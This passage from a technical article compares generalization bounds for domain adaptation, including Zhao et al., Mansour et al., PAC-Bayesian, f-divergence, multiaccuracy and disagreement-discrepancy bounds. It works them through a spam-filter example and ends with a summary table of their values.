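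Zhao and colleagues give an example in which their bound appears tighter, but only because the paper gives λ as 1 when it is ½. The example uses the shifted intervals before any mapping, with source inputs between −1 and 0 and target inputs between 1 and 2. H consists of classifiers that output 0 on one interval and 1 everywhere else. The classifier that outputs 0 only from −1 to −½ makes no source mistakes and is wrong on half the target, so λ is at most ½. No classifier in H does better, because an interval that reached the 0-labelled inputs of both domains would cover all the 1-labelled inputs between them. The labelling functions differ on half the inputs of each domain, so the new term is also ½. The half-divergence is 1 in this example, so neither bound is useful.

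Even the figure of ½ depends on how each labelling function is defined outside its own domain. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the difference between the labelling functions is ill-defined when one domain contains inputs that the other never produces. In the example, the source does not determine f_S between 1 and 2, and Zhao and colleagues set it to 1 there. If each labelling function instead equalled the other outside its own domain, the difference would be 0, and if each took the opposite value, it would be 1. λ avoids this ambiguity because it uses each labelling function only on inputs from its own domain.

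Where the inputs do overlap, measuring the difference requires labels from both the new and existing users for the same messages. The provider would have to ask the new user to mark the existing users' mail, or ask both to mark the new user's mail.

Noisy labels are the case where the new term helps. A noisy labelling function has values such as 0.1 and 0.9, so it doesn't belong to a class of 0-or-1 classifiers. But if it comes from flipping a fixed share of the labels given by a rule in H, the proof still works, because h is further from the noisy labels exactly where it disagrees with that rule. For the original mailboxes with one label in ten wrong, λ is 0.28, while the difference between the labelling functions is only 0.08. The noise now counts once, in the source error, instead of three times, so the bound for the filter "at least 4" falls from 0.58 to 0.38, close to the true target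 error of 0.34.

### Comparing classifiers with each other

Mansour and colleagues compare the best classifiers for the two domains. Let h_S* be the classifier in H with the lowest source error and h_T* the one with the lowest target error. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h_T*) + ε_S(h, h_S*) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + ε_S(h_S*, h_T*).

When the source and target mailboxes are identical and one label in ten is wrong, the rule "at least 4" is the best classifier for both. For that rule, the bound without λ is 0.1, which is the true target error, whereas the bound with λ is 0.3. Finding the best target classifier h_T* and its error requires target labels.

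Germain and co-authors take another route in their work on *PAC-Bayesian* bounds, which apply to a filter that draws a classifier at random for each message. The learner chooses the probability distribution ρ from which it draws. Suppose we draw two classifiers independently from ρ and show them the same message. If they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and if they agree, they are both right or both wrong. The average error of the random filter is therefore half the probability that the two disagree plus the probability that both are wrong. Subtracting the source version of this equation from the target version gives

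ε_T(ρ) = ε_S(ρ) + ½ [change in disagreement] + [change in the probability that both are wrong].

Their bound uses the absolute value of each change. The learner can estimate the change in disagreement from unlabelled mail, and this change involves only the learner's chosen distribution ρ, with no maximum over pairs in H. The second change replaces λ. It is zero when the domains coincide, however noisy the labels are, while λ still contains the noise from both domains.

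Suppose the provider uses "at least 4" for a random half of the original mail and "at least 5" for the rest. The random filter's average error is 0.05 on the existing users' mail and 0.15 on the new user's. Half the disagreement and the probability that both draws are wrong each rise from 0.025 to 0.075, so each contributes 0.05 to the increase in error. The term that replaces λ is the change in the probability that both draws are wrong, which is 0.05 here, while λ is 0.1.

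But the provider can't observe that second change without the new user's labels. If ρ always picks the same filter, two draws never disagree, and the probability that both are wrong is the filter's error. The equation then reduces to the target error being equal to the source error plus the difference between the two. This difference can also be much larger than λ. In the shape-and-colour example, it is ½ for the colour rule although λ is 0, because it also includes the change that the H-divergence bound covers with its divergence term.

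### Improving the other terms

Some recent bounds keep λ and improve the other terms. Wang and Mao (2024) improve the divergence term in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*. An *f-divergence* averages a convex function of the ratio between two probability densities, and the best-known example is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They keep the user's classifier fixed and let only the other classifier vary. They also remove an absolute value that made an earlier bound of this type overestimate the distance between domains. Training methods based on the new divergence did better than the earlier method on three standard benchmarks.

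For classification error, the simplest KL version replaces the half-divergence with √(2D). Each other classifier in H disagrees with the fixed classifier at some rate on the source and some rate on the target, and D is the largest KL divergence between these two rates. For the filter "at least 4", the rule "at least 5" gives the largest divergence, with disagreement rates of 0.1 and 0.3. D is then about 0.15, so √(2D) is about 0.55, while the half-divergence is 0.2. The KL version improves on earlier f-divergence bounds, but it isn't necessarily smaller than the original bound.

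Wang and Mao write that λ "might be inevitable", but also that replacing it with the *cross-domain error* is simple. This is the smaller of the error of f_S on the target and the error of f_T on the source. When labels are certain, it equals the term used by Zhao and colleagues, and the replacement needs a similar condition on H. With the two constant rules and the shared labelling function, Wang and Mao's divergence and the cross-domain error are both 0, but the target error of "always 1" is still 1.

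The source error can also go. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, defines the *shift multiaccuracy error* of h as

M(h) = max_{f in H} [ ε_T(h, f) − ε_S(f) ],

and proves that ε_T(h) ≤ M(h) + λ. M(h) is small if h disagrees with each classifier f on the target no more often than f is wrong on the source. The proof takes two steps. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the disagreement between h and h*, and by the definition of M(h), that disagreement is at most ε_S(h*) + M(h). Labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to estimate M(h).

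When the domains are identical and the lowest error in H is e, λ is 2e and the original bound for the best classifier is 3e. The new bound is 2e for any h with M(h) = 0. Stavropoulos shows how to get close to this with an existing algorithm that calls an ordinary learner repeatedly, though the classifier it returns may have to be randomized.

A lower bound doesn't always mean a better filter. In the example of identical mailboxes with one label in ten wrong, the filter "at least 4" has M = 0.02, because it disagrees with "always spam" on 60% of the mail and "always spam" is wrong on 58%. Its bound is 0.22. A second filter that reverses one in ten of the first filter's answers at random imitates the noisy labels perfectly, so its M is 0 and its bound is 0.2. But its true error is 0.18, compared with 0.1 for the first filter.

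Stavropoulos treats λ as unavoidable in the worst case and warns against reweighting source examples to reduce the divergence, because the new weights can raise λ by any amount without anyone noticing.

### Assuming that the labels are not the worst possible

Rosenfeld and Garg drop λ and make an assumption instead. They train a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the user's classifier h on the source and disagree with it on the target. For any classifier h′, let

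Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)

be the change in its disagreement with h. The assumption is that the true labels are no worse for h than the critic is, so that ε_T(h) − ε_S(h) ≤ Δ(h, critic). With n_S source and n_T target examples, it follows with probability at least 1 − δ that

**ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, critic) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ),**

where the hats mark values measured on the samples. There is no VC dimension in the formula because h and the critic are fixed when the provider measures them on held-out data.

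Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from the sampling term. Making it therefore amounts to assuming the conclusion, but in a form that is easier to judge. Someone who believes the features are good enough for a simple rule to label both domains can also believe that some simple critic will disagree with h on the target more than the true labels do.

Adding λ would make the assumption unnecessary. The ideal joint hypothesis belongs to H, so the best critic in H has a Δ at least as large as that of h*. The three-line proof then gives

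ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + max_{h′ in H} Δ(h, h′) + λ

for any labels at all. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound is this inequality without λ, and their assumption covers the difference.

In the threshold example with three possible target labellings, the best threshold critic for the rule t = 0.5 has a Δ of 0.5, so the bound is 0.5 for all three. It holds for the first two labellings, but the true error under the third is 1. The bound also fails in the original mailboxes, where it is 0.2 for "at least 4" but the true error is 0.3, because the new user wants the shop offers.

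The method has done much better on real tasks. Rosenfeld and Garg tested it on 11 image benchmarks, with linear critics and δ = 0.01. When the critic used the network's *logits*, its raw scores for each class, the bound held in 98.9% of cases and was 15 percentage points from the true error on average. When the critic used all the network's features, the bound held every time, but the average gap was 28 points. Four methods that estimate accuracy from a network's confidence came closer, with average gaps of 7 to 11 points, but they overestimated accuracy in at least 70% of cases.

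Whether the critic takes logits or features as input changes what the bound assumes. A critic with fewer inputs can disagree less, so the bound is lower and more likely to fail. When Rosenfeld and Garg reduced the features further, to a few principal components, the bound eventually became invalid.

These results exclude networks trained with domain-adversarial methods such as DANN, for which the bound based on logits held in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg had reason to expect this, because the places where h and the critic disagree can serve as a domain classifier with an accuracy of (1 + Δ)/2. Adversarial training makes domain classifiers fail, so it also makes Δ small, whether or not the target error is small. Once the map has aligned the shifted intervals, every critic has a Δ of 0. The bound for the rule "1 above ½" is then 0, but the rule's target error is 1.

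*ODD* tries to tighten the bound. It first restores λ for domains with different labelling functions, notes that computing it requires target labels, and then sets it to zero by assuming a single labelling function. Its new idea is to give less weight to the critic's disagreements on target inputs that a domain classifier can't distinguish from source inputs. This requires another assumption about labels, that h makes no more mistakes on the target than on the source where the domains overlap. The filter "at least 4" violates this assumption, because messages with score 4 appear in both mailboxes and the filter is wrong about them only in the new one.

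With logits and without adversarial training, the average gap fell from 15 to 12 points, but the share of cases in which the bound held also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%. (The earlier figure of 89 in 94 comes from the paper's significance test, which counts slightly differently.) Since δ was 0.01, a valid bound should fail in at most about 1% of cases.

Another weakness is that training may not find the critic with the largest Δ. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that minimizing the loss Rosenfeld and Garg use to train the critic can fail to find it when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data and a fully flexible critic. The critic should disagree with h on any input that is more common in the target than in the source. With ten classes, the critic that minimizes this loss still agrees with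 h on inputs up to 1.8 times as common in the target. This makes Δ too small and the bound too low.

Marchant and colleagues propose a different loss, which depends only on the probability p that the critic assigns to h's answer. They compared it with the old loss on 130 combinations of data and model, and the new loss gave the larger Δ in almost 80% of them. The new loss also made the bounds more reliable, but when δ was small, the bounds from both losses failed more often than δ allows.

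With three or more classes, minimising the new loss doesn't always give the largest Δ, although the paper also states that it does. Suppose an input has a share of 0.4 in the source and 0.6 in the target, and let p be the probability the critic gives to h's answer. The loss is −0.4 log p − 0.6 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.4. If the critic then gives 0.3 to each of two other classes, its first choice is still h's answer, even though disagreeing would have added 0.2 to Δ. So a small Δ can still result from a failure of training, whichever loss was used.

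### What each bound needs to know about the target

The table gives each bound's value for the filter "at least 4" with unlimited data. In the first case, the users disagree about score 4. In the second, they have the same mail and tastes, but one label in ten is wrong.

| Bound | What it has in place of λ | Users disagree | Same users, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-divergence bound | λ itself | 0.3 | 0.3 |
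| Zhao and colleagues, repaired | Difference between the labelling functions | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Mansour and colleagues | Lowest target error, plus disagreement between the best source and target classifiers | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Germain and co-authors, one filter | Change in the probability that two drawn classifiers are both wrong | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Wang and Mao, KL version | λ itself | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Stavropoulos | λ itself, but no source error | 0.3 | 0.22 |
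| Rosenfeld and Garg | Assumption that the critic is worse than the truth | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| True target error | | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The alternatives mostly help with noise, which λ counts twice even though noise doesn't make transfer harder. When the users really disagree, the only bound below 0.3 is wrong, and it is also the only one the provider could calculate without the new user's labels.

Any valid bound on the target error that uses no target labels and assumes nothing about them must be at least 1, because the new user's labels might contradict the filter on every message.
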